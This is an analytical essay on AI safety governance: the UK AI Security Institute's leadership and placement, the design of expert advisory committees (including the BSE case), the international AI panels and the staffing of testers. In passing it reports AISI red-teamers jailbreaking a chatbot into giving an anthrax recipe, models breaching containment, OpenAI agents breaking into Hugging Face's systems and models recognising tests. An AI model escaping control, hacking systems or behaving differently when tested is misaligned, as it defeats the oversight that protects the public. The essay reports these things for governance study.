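Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The advantage was that the person briefing the prime minister knew what the testers had found, how sure they were and what they had not yet tried, without relying on someone else's summary.

But a prime minister could not get a second opinion on AISI's work from an adviser who helped to run AISI. Leung's advisory job also went well beyond safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has set aside for data centres. So she was helping to expand Britain's AI industry while leading technical work on its dangers. No public evidence suggests that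 this changed a test result, but an outsider would have had trouble telling if it had.

Leung stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and the government said it would later appoint another adviser to the prime minister. It would do well to choose someone from outside AISI who can read the institute's raw results, so that the prime minister gets two technical views instead of one.

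### The 2026 reorganisation and the debate about AISI's form

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department that housed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Cabinet Office first announced that the institute would move there. Two days later a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), instead placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which takes in Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a ministers' letter confirmed the new office in September. AISI is therefore assigned to the prime minister's own department. As of 30 November, the institute's web page for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed it in the old department.

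The move brings AISI about as close to the head of government as a unit can get, but it also puts the institute in the same office as the AI Taskforce, whose job is to use AI to transform public services and increase growth. The taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and reports directly to the prime minister. If AISI's findings conflict with the taskforce's plans, the prime minister will hear the case for growth from one of the country's best-known scientists. The separation of testing from promotion, established when AISI was founded, therefore matters more now than it did in 2023.

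Other AI work has moved further away. Koopman reports that the business department has AI investment and infrastructure, that cyber security has gone to the culture department, and that Narayan works across two departments. AISI's results on hacking now have to go to another department to reach the officials who make cyber policy. Parliament has also had some trouble reaching the institute. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting. The reorganisation and the change of director may explain the delay, but a unit this close to a prime minister should answer members of Parliament faster.

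By October the debate covered what form AISI should take as well as where in government it should sit. In September the White House had asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The labs restored access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Britain's first factory laws achieved little until the state created inspectors in 1833. He promised to legislate wherever necessary. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

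According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in July that AISI has world-class technical skill but no connection to regulatory action. It said a dedicated regulator should be able to compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose keeping AISI as a research body but making it less reliant on early access. They want it to do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done, and to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. They concede that helping these companies would need a wider mandate.

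The case for a separate regulator is stronger than the case for turning AISI into one. Labs now share information with AISI's researchers voluntarily, and they would probably share less with people who could block a release. A separate regulator could use its powers to get the evidence and rely on AISI's engineers to interpret it, as long as it had enough technical staff to question their conclusions. Supporters of the proposal about testing companies overlook a conflict of interest. If AISI helps to build a British testing industry, it will have a stake in that industry's reputation when it has to say that one of those companies ran a poor test.

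### Writing an adviser's terms

Governments tend to appoint advisers who get along with everyone and to leave the terms of the appointment vague. Those terms matter when the adviser has bad news, so the government should write them down and publish them at the start. The first is the remit, which should make the adviser responsible for saying what the evidence shows and leave the promotion of AI to someone else. Five more terms follow, in the easiest order for a drafter to settle them. The time limits are suggestions.

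1. Right of access. List the decisions that cannot go to a minister without the adviser's written view, such as restricting a model, signing an agreement with a lab or responding to a serious incident. Let the adviser see the papers in draft, and guarantee a meeting with the head of government within a day when the adviser calls a matter urgent. CAISI's experience with Mythos and Fable shows why the list has to cover the decision itself. The centre did its tests, but nobody had to consider them.

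2. Right to publish. Make publication the default, for example 30 days after the minister receives a finding. A minister who wants to hold something back for security reasons should have to say so in writing, and the adviser should be free to disclose that a finding exists. Without such a term a government can simply stop publication, as the American administration did with CAISI's model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer.

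3. Staff. Give the adviser a few technical people, a budget that the host department can't quietly cut, and access to raw test results. The adviser to a head of government should not also manage the unit that produces those results, or nobody at the centre will be in a position to question them.

4. Tenure. Set a fixed term that does not end when the prime minister or minister leaves, and list the grounds for dismissal. Four or five years is long enough to learn how the government works. Technical knowledge of AI goes stale faster than that, so an adviser who comes from research should keep one day a week for it.

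5. A second channel for dissent. Name someone outside the adviser's chain of command to whom staff and other government scientists can take a disagreement. For AISI, the government's chief scientific adviser would be a natural choice. That person should have a duty to put both views before the minister on the same page, with the assumptions behind each number. In 1942 Tizard and Blackett had worked out within weeks why Lindemann's figure was too high, but no official had the job of setting their figures beside his for Churchill to compare.

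## Setting up expert advisory committees

An advisory committee can give a minister a second opinion from people who do not work for the government. Its members meet for a few days a year and keep their ordinary jobs, so a government can consult a virologist, a network engineer and a machine-learning researcher who would never join the civil service. They risk little by contradicting officials, and the public may trust them more than it trusts a ministry.

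The drawbacks also come from working part-time. A group that meets four times a year can't advise a minister who has to decide within days. After the committee delivers a report, none of its members check whether the department acted on it. Members without security clearance cannot read secret material, and those with clearance see only what officials think to show them. With frontier AI, commercial secrecy also limits what members see, because a lab will hesitate to give its confidential safety evidence to a professor who also advises a competitor.

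### Two American models

How well an expert advisory committee works depends largely on who picks its members, who sets its questions, whether it meets in public, how it handles conflicts of interest and who does the work between meetings. Two American arrangements are opposites on most of these points.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of the outside groups that advise US federal agencies, about a thousand in a typical year. Congress passed it partly because industries were using advisory committees to lobby agencies in private. JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics with security clearances, who have studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. The act does not apply to JASON because agencies buy its studies through a contractor.

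Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, officials choose a committee's members, who must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Courts have been reluctant to define balance, so the rule restrains agencies less than it seems to. By contrast, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked the group to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost the contract, although another Pentagon office soon took it over. Ann Finkbeiner tells the story in *The Jasons* (2006).

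Letting members choose new members keeps clients from packing the group, but members tend to pick people like themselves. In JASON's case, that has mostly meant physicists. When JASON studied AI for the Pentagon in 2017, it reported that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". That may have been a fair account of opinion at the time, but it was poor guidance on where the field was going. A group with more machine-learning researchers might have been less sure.

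A committee under the act works from a charter that the agency writes and must renew every two years. A federal employee approves each agenda, attends each meeting and can adjourn it. JASON's sponsors also propose studies, but the group can decline a proposal. Some European bodies have a formal right to start their own work, which matters most when officials would prefer not to ask for advice. The EU's ethics advisers, who published advice on AI in November 2026, can answer a request from the European Commission or choose their own subject, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

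The act also requires agencies to announce meetings in advance, admit the public and keep minutes, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. JASON meets in private and publishes only some of its reports.

The act has a well-known gap on conflicts of interest. An agency can appoint someone as an individual expert, who must disclose financial interests and stay out of matters that affect them. But if the agency appoints the same person as the representative of an industry or another group, most of those rules don't apply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies were appointing people as representatives even though they wanted the members' own expertise.

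Committees under the act usually depend on the host agency for staff, so the agency's officials often write the first draft. JASON's members do the work themselves, over several weeks each summer in California. In 2006 they reviewed research by the nuclear weapons laboratories on how plutonium ages, and concluded that the cores of most American warhead types would last at least a century. Governments need a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which outsiders with full access to secret data check whether a laboratory's safety claim follows from its evidence.

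A government could use both models for AI. A small group with security clearances, time set aside for the work and a say over its membership could examine confidential evidence from labs and publish its conclusions without revealing that evidence. Questions about how much risk the public should accept need an open committee with a wider membership, because closed meetings would give companies the private influence that Congress tried to end in 1972.

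### How "most unlikely" came to mean "safe"

In November 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle and always kills them. By early 1988 the agriculture ministry suspected that cattle caught it from feed made from other animals' remains. Sick cattle were still going into human food. The ministry was responsible for farmers' prosperity as well as food safety, and it hesitated to pay for destroying the animals. When it consulted the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, he asked for a panel of outside experts.

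The government chose Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party whose other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. All were distinguished, but none specialised in the family of diseases that includes BSE. Their job was to examine what BSE meant for animal and human health and to advise on any measures needed. Civil servants from the agriculture and health departments served as their secretariat.

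The working party began well. It first met on 20 June 1988 and immediately advised the government to destroy sick cattle. The ministry made this compulsory within seven weeks. Officials had already been discussing the idea for months, so the outsiders' authority was probably what led the ministry to act. The group also recommended watching for changes in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar illness in people. The surveillance unit set up afterwards identified the first human victims of BSE.

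In its February 1989 report, the group had to estimate the danger BSE posed to people with almost no direct evidence. BSE and similar diseases can take years to appear, so the absence of human cases proved little. The group reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had been common in Britain for two centuries without any sign of harming people. If BSE behaved like scrapie, it was probably harmless to people too. The report called it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious".

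The first statement lost its qualifications over the next few years. The working party had called the risk remote partly because sick animals were now being kept out of the food supply, but the report did not make clear that its conclusion depended on this. It also advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs, but did not extend that advice to food for everyone else. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone's *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005) quotes Southwood's later explanation that a wider ban had seemed "a no-goer" with the ministry. The scientists had guessed at what the ministry would accept, and readers took the absence of wider advice as a finding that adults were safe.

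Neither department reviewed the reasoning critically. The government banned the suspect organs from all human food in November 1989, but it presented the ban as extra caution. Inspectors and slaughterhouse workers who believed the danger was theoretical had little reason to be careful, and infected material continued to get into food.

In May 1990 a pet cat died of a disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the comparison behind the estimate looked weaker. That month Acheson announced that beef was safe to eat, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of CJD, most probably because of BSE. This form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

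A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they ran a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry called a mistake. It criticised the working party for not explaining the basis of its estimate, and the departments for treating the working party's report for years as if it had settled the science. It also concluded that committees should give their reasons and state their uncertainty, and that departments should keep enough expertise in-house to understand and evaluate the advice.

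The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Scrapie was a sensible comparison in 1989, and a better-chosen committee might well have given the same odds. The report's more avoidable failure was not listing what would change its conclusion. If it had said that the comparison would weaken once an animal resistant to scrapie caught BSE, officials would have found it harder to dismiss the cat's infection.

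### The AI committees in 2026

Four bodies now do this sort of work on AI at the highest level.

| Body | Size and selection | Powers | Output and pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (United States) | 13 members named in March 2026, with room for 24; the president appoints them | Advises the president | Reports on particular subjects, including one on AI risk commissioned in October 2026 |
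| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts; the European Commission selects them | Can send formal alerts to the AI Office | Alerts and advice as needed; two regular meetings and a special one between June and November 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members; the secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | None over states or labs | One report a year, plus short briefs |
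| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 contributors under one chair; governments nominate an advisory panel | None over states or labs | One report a year, plus shorter updates |

#### The President's council

President Trump named the first members of his science and technology advisory council on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted 12 technology executives among the 13 members. The other is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) called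 the membership a striking departure from the councils of the four administrations it compared, although the White House had said more appointments would follow. The order establishing the council requires "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

The council's members know things about chips, data centres and corporate decisions that few professors could find out. But the council now has to report on AI's risks, and several members stand to gain or lose a great deal from what the government decides about AI. Meta, Google and Nvidia have also signed the White House accord under which AI companies hire their own auditors. A reassuring report from this council would convince few people who were already worried. A warning of serious danger would carry unusual weight because it would go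 against the members' interests, unless it mainly concerned models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no one among the first 13 members.

The council could make its report more credible by publishing each member's holdings, recusing members from passages about their own companies, and having CAISSI's engineers check the technical claims. The US National Academies could review the draft. They have already produced a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cybersecurity, a faster format than their usual reports (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

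#### The EU's scientific panel

The European panel is the only one of the four with a legal procedure for prompting regulators to examine a lab. Under the EU's AI Act, its experts must be independent of companies that provide AI. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter rules, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The office can then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, and the Commission can eventually impose fines. The panel may also ask the Commission to request documents it needs for its own work, but in both cases the Commission decides whether to act.

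The panel took office in June 2026, almost two years after the act became law. Since a special meeting on 9 October, it has contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Because the companies have to answer, helping to write these questions gives the panel more influence than most committees get from a long report. The Commission's account mentions no formal alert so far.

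The EU has put interest groups in an Advisory Forum separate from its expert panel, and the forum's two new chairs represent commercial and non-commercial views. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, took part in the forum's meeting on 16 November. This arrangement seems good because companies get a hearing, and readers of the panel's advice do not have to guess which of its experts were speaking for an employer.

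#### The UN panel

Most governments have far less expertise to draw on than the EU or the United States. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its July report that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess frontier models themselves. The panel's reports may be the only independent assessment some of them get. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to summarising existing research on non-military AI. The panel may not prescribe policy, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

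The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew its members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in a Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish how they would write reports and settle disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

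An American official also complained to reporters about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The UN therefore influenced the choice of members more than the panel's later independence might suggest. The same three bodies now provide staff for the panel's secretariat, but this falls well short of control, because the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and nobody at the UN approves the findings.

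Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Members must disclose their interests, but that requirement doesn't settle what to do about a conflict once it is disclosed. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each of its working groups. Such a limit would let the panel hear from people who have built frontier models without letting them dominate a chapter.

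The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Reaching agreement among 40 people makes a report less precise. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this will weaken accountability in policies that copy it. In its chapter on information, the report does say that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, so he may overstate the effect, but governments borrow definitions more often than findings.

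#### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's page on the report. AISI coordinated the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024). Its 75 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

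Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on AISI's advisory board. His presence probably helps these bodies share evidence, but it also makes them less useful as checks on one another. For example, both reports describe the same "evidence dilemma", so a minister who reads both should not count them as two fully independent opinions.

### Can an annual report keep up?

These bodies are fast by the standards of international science. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each assessment cycle, and its biodiversity counterpart takes about three. This is partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel skips that step, and it published its preliminary report less than five months after it was appointed.

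The labs are faster still. The UN report came out on 1 July 2026, and three weeks later *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. By the start of December, two newer OpenAI models had overtaken the one it covered, GPT-5.6, on AISI's Zero Energy test. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a conference in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

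The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long in a year. Even if a report came out every six months, as the Oxford initiative wanted from each working group, they would become roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long between editions. Drafting adds to the delay, because writers have to stop collecting evidence some time before they publish.

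An annual report can help a government with matters that change slowly, such as why tests mislead, how safeguards tend to fail, and where experts disagree and why, but not with deciding whether to worry about a model released last week. A finding that models can recognise tests will probably stay useful for years, even when every score in the same chapter is out of date. Annual reports also give countries a common starting point for negotiations.

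Shorter papers fill part of the gap. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, says that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might follow. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The Southwood report needed this kind of wording in its headline finding. The press release also declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much more quotable and could lose its context just as the Southwood report's "most unlikely" did.

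Two months is quick for 40 part-time members on six continents, but it was too slow for the first decisions about the incident. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments should leave those first decisions to in-house staff or to an emergency group like Britain's SAGE. A committee can help beforehand by briefly listing, for each important finding, the new results that would overturn it. The in-house team can then watch for those results and call the committee back when one appears rather than wait for the next edition.

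## Hiring and keeping technical staff

An in-house team needs people who can question contractors, check labs' claims and brief ministers. The labs want to hire the same people and can pay them several times as much.

### The skills one test needs

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts. It eventually gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

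Machine-learning researchers can design attacks on a model's safeguards because they know how models are trained to refuse requests and where that training tends to fail. Software engineers build the system that sends the prompts and records the answers. If the model produces a recipe for a biological weapon, a microbiologist has to judge whether it would work, since one crucial mistake may make it useless to a terrorist. A statistician has to estimate how often the attack succeeds and how many failed attempts would justify calling the safeguard sound. For a hacking test, the team needs security specialists who can build a realistic network and recognise a real break-in. Someone also has to explain the results to a minister without leaving out the uncertainty.

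The AI Security Institute's chemistry and biology team combines machine-learning researchers and software engineers with virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists, according to the institute's 2026 job advertisements.

The British civil service has traditionally relied on generalists, who move from one subject to another every few years. A good generalist can run the budget, negotiate with a lab and follow a written test procedure, but will struggle when the procedure stops working. For example, a model may fail a task because a question was flawed, or pass it by trying every possible answer. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) points out that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out which happened. A generalist will not know what looks odd in those pages. For one research post, the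 AI Security Institute selected candidates partly on their knowledge of how developers design and train frontier models, and partly on how well they wrote and spoke.

Few people are good at both research and advice. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* to lead the institute alongside its director. It asked for a "significant body of research work in frontier AI" and said the role would include advising ministers and the national security community. For less senior posts, it is easier to hire a researcher and an adviser and have them work together.

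### Two budgets and two ratios

The British testing body, AISI, has far more funding than its American counterpart, CAISSI, but published estimates of the gap differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In July, Transformer had put it at about $15 million, with AISI's almost six times as large.

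Transformer's figure and the Associated Press's start from roughly the same British budget but differ in whether they count a loan to the American centre. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the American centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. With half the loan included, the centre had $15 million for 2026, and the British budget was 5.9 times that. Without the loan the ratio is 8.8, so "about an eighth" slightly overstates the centre's relative funding. Fiscal year 2026 ended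 on 30 September, so Transformer's figure was appropriate in July and the Associated Press's in November.

Two other figures can mislead. The £360 million that The New York Times mentions is the British government's total backing for AISI, not an annual budget, so comparing it with CAISI's $10 million would make AISI's funding look almost 50 times as large. Congress appropriated $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. That sum includes CAISI's $10 million, according to a letter to Congress from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and more than 20 other organisations.

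| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million, or about $88 million (mid-2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's staff (July 2026) |
| Advertised pay for researchers | Most offers £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000 (May 2026) | $120,579 to $195,200 (December 2025) |
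| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts, but British only for some sensitive ones | US citizens for the post advertised in December 2025 |

AISI's headcount comes from the annual report of its former host department, DSIT (2026), and CAISI's comes from Transformer's comparison. IFP estimates that one technical employee at the American centre costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would employ about 28 people for a year and leave almost nothing for computing.

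Several proposals would give CAISI more money. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would need $84 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries.

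### Public pay and lab pay

The two advertised pay ranges have almost the same maximum, about $195,000, so AISI's larger staff reflects a larger budget and easier hiring, not better salaries.

AI labs pay far more than governments. Median pay for software engineers in the AI industry is more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Advertised pay for researchers at either testing body tops out at less than 40% of that figure. The gap is wider still for the researchers governments most want. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

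Public employers can offset a little of their lower pay with pensions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes 28.97% of an employee's base salary, but nothing on the technical allowance, which is part of the advertised pay. Promotion does not add much. AISI's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the head of the institute might earn only 12% more than its best-paid researchers.

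### Ways to hire

Hiring speed can matter as much as pay. Candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The average American federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, which is longer than a candidate with an offer from a lab will usually wait.

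The first step is to get permission to skip the normal competition. British law requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, can make exceptions. AISI approached it in 2024, and together they devised "Class Approvals", under which the commission approves a type of post and a method of assessment in advance. AISI can then fill those posts without a full open competition for each one, though candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission started with a small number of posts, monitored how AISI used them, and raised the limit once it was satisfied. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Other governments could copy this fairly easily, because the regulator keeps control of the rules without having to examine every candidate.

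American agencies can use "direct-hire authority", which removes most of the rules on ranking applicants and covers technical AI roles until 2028. They have more freedom when hiring into the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs filled outside the usual competitive process. CAISI's recruitment can still seem daunting to outsiders. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice for a research scientist gave candidates 25 days in December 2025 to apply through the federal jobs website. Candidates had to list the hours they worked in each relevant job, and reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

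Governments can offer technical staff special pay. AISI adds its technical allowance to a civil service base salary and sets the total outside the government's pay framework for digital staff. American agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the federal personnel office, but salary and bonuses together were capped at $250,600 in 2025. The personnel office can lift that cap for "critical" positions. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need salaries above the ordinary scale.

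A government can also hire people for a fixed term, which both countries call a "tour of duty". The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows who spend one or two years in federal agencies. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so many technical people will consider government work if applying is easy. Most of them will not be experts in testing frontier models, though, and each agency has to fund its own fellows' salaries. AISI has advertised six-month posts suited to recent master's graduates and early doctoral students, which are long enough for them to help with an experiment but not to replace a senior tester.

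In a secondment, an employer temporarily lends someone to the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, and share the cost. It does not cover companies, where most frontier expertise is. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, and DSIT brought outsiders into the British government through an Expert Exchange. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page also mentions guest researchers. Governments need strict conflict-of-interest rules for testers on loan from a lab.

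Governments need some experts for only a few days a month. The United States can appoint them as "special government employees", who work up to 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. This works for a virologist who designs one part of a test of an AI model and returns to check the results. It works less well in an emergency, unless the paperwork is already complete.

Security clearance can take longer than the rest of the hiring process. A top-secret clearance in the United States took about eight months on average in 2024, so a fellow on a two-year term might spend a third of it unable to read the most sensitive material. In Britain, the residence requirement is the larger obstacle. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the ordinary clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the country, and Developed Vetting, the most thorough check, requires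 at least ten. AISI's chemistry and biology team advertises only for British nationals, and requires about five years of residence even for the ordinary clearance. An engineer who moves to London from a Californian lab can start on unclassified tests straight away, but may not be able to see the intelligence needed to understand why a result matters. A testing body should start the paperwork on the day someone accepts an offer, and let people without clearance do as much of its work as is safe.

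### Who comes and who leaves

Technical staff want more than money. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that one reason he moved from the labs to government was that coordination is important and under-resourced. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Unlike a lab, AISI can also offer early access to models from several competing companies and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count recruiting top technical people among the institute's successes.

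Experts who accept a large pay cut to work for government are probably more likely than those in industry to worry about AI, and more likely to be young or already well off. That makes it even more useful to have outsiders check their work.

Much less is known about how long staff stay. Neither body appears to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence is mostly about senior staff. The head of AISI has changed twice since the start of 2025, counting the appointment of an interim director. Its careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September 2026. Some turnover is expected in an organisation that recruits people for tours of duty. But when a chief scientist and a chief technology officer leave close together, the organisation could lose a lot of knowledge,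 including why the team abandoned earlier tests.

CAISSI's position is worse. Its director resigned in July 2026 after a few months, and the White House had removed the previous director within days. In November it still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They might have more influence there, but three people are a large loss to a centre that has perhaps 30. Transformer suggests that a firm legal basis would help CAISSI attract talent, which seems right, since few people will give up a lab salary for an office that might soon be reorganised.

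### How many testers are enough?

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for the work. All of its assumptions are illustrative except where a source is given.

AISI evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), or about 15 a year. Suppose that a team tests each model in five risk areas, and that each area takes 12 person-weeks:

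15 releases × 5 risk areas × 12 person-weeks = 900 person-weeks a year

After holidays, training and volunteering days, an AISI employee has about 44 working weeks a year. If half of that time goes on research, new tests and briefings, each person has 22 weeks left for testing releases. A team of 100 then has 2,200 person-weeks, which is ample for all 15 models. A team of 30 has 660, enough for 11 of them.

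Testing a model's safeguards will not keep taking 12 person-weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to get past safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If testing safeguards takes only four times as long as assumed and the other four areas don't change, each release needs 96 person-weeks instead of 60, and the team of 30 can cover only six models.

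Tests of hacking ability may also become too easy within months. IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work, which looks too optimistic for hacking. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded this trend.

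Annual totals also don't show how work peaks before a release. If three labs offer models in the same fortnight and want answers by the end of it, the original assumptions call for 180 person-weeks of work in two weeks, or 90 people doing nothing else. Even AISI would have to leave out some of that work.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can write test code, run attacks and sort through the results. Suppose 8 of an evaluation's 12 person-weeks go on this kind of work and the other 4 on choosing what to test, interpreting the results and writing them up. If agents cut the 8 weeks to 2, but people need an extra week to check the agents' work, each evaluation takes 7 person-weeks.

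| Illustrative case | Person-weeks per release | Releases a team of 100 can cover | Releases a team of 30 can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 60 | 36 | 11 |
| Safeguards take four times as long to test | 96 | 22 | 6 |
| Original assumptions, with agents | 35 | 62 | 18 |
| Harder safeguards, with agents | 56 | 39 | 11 |

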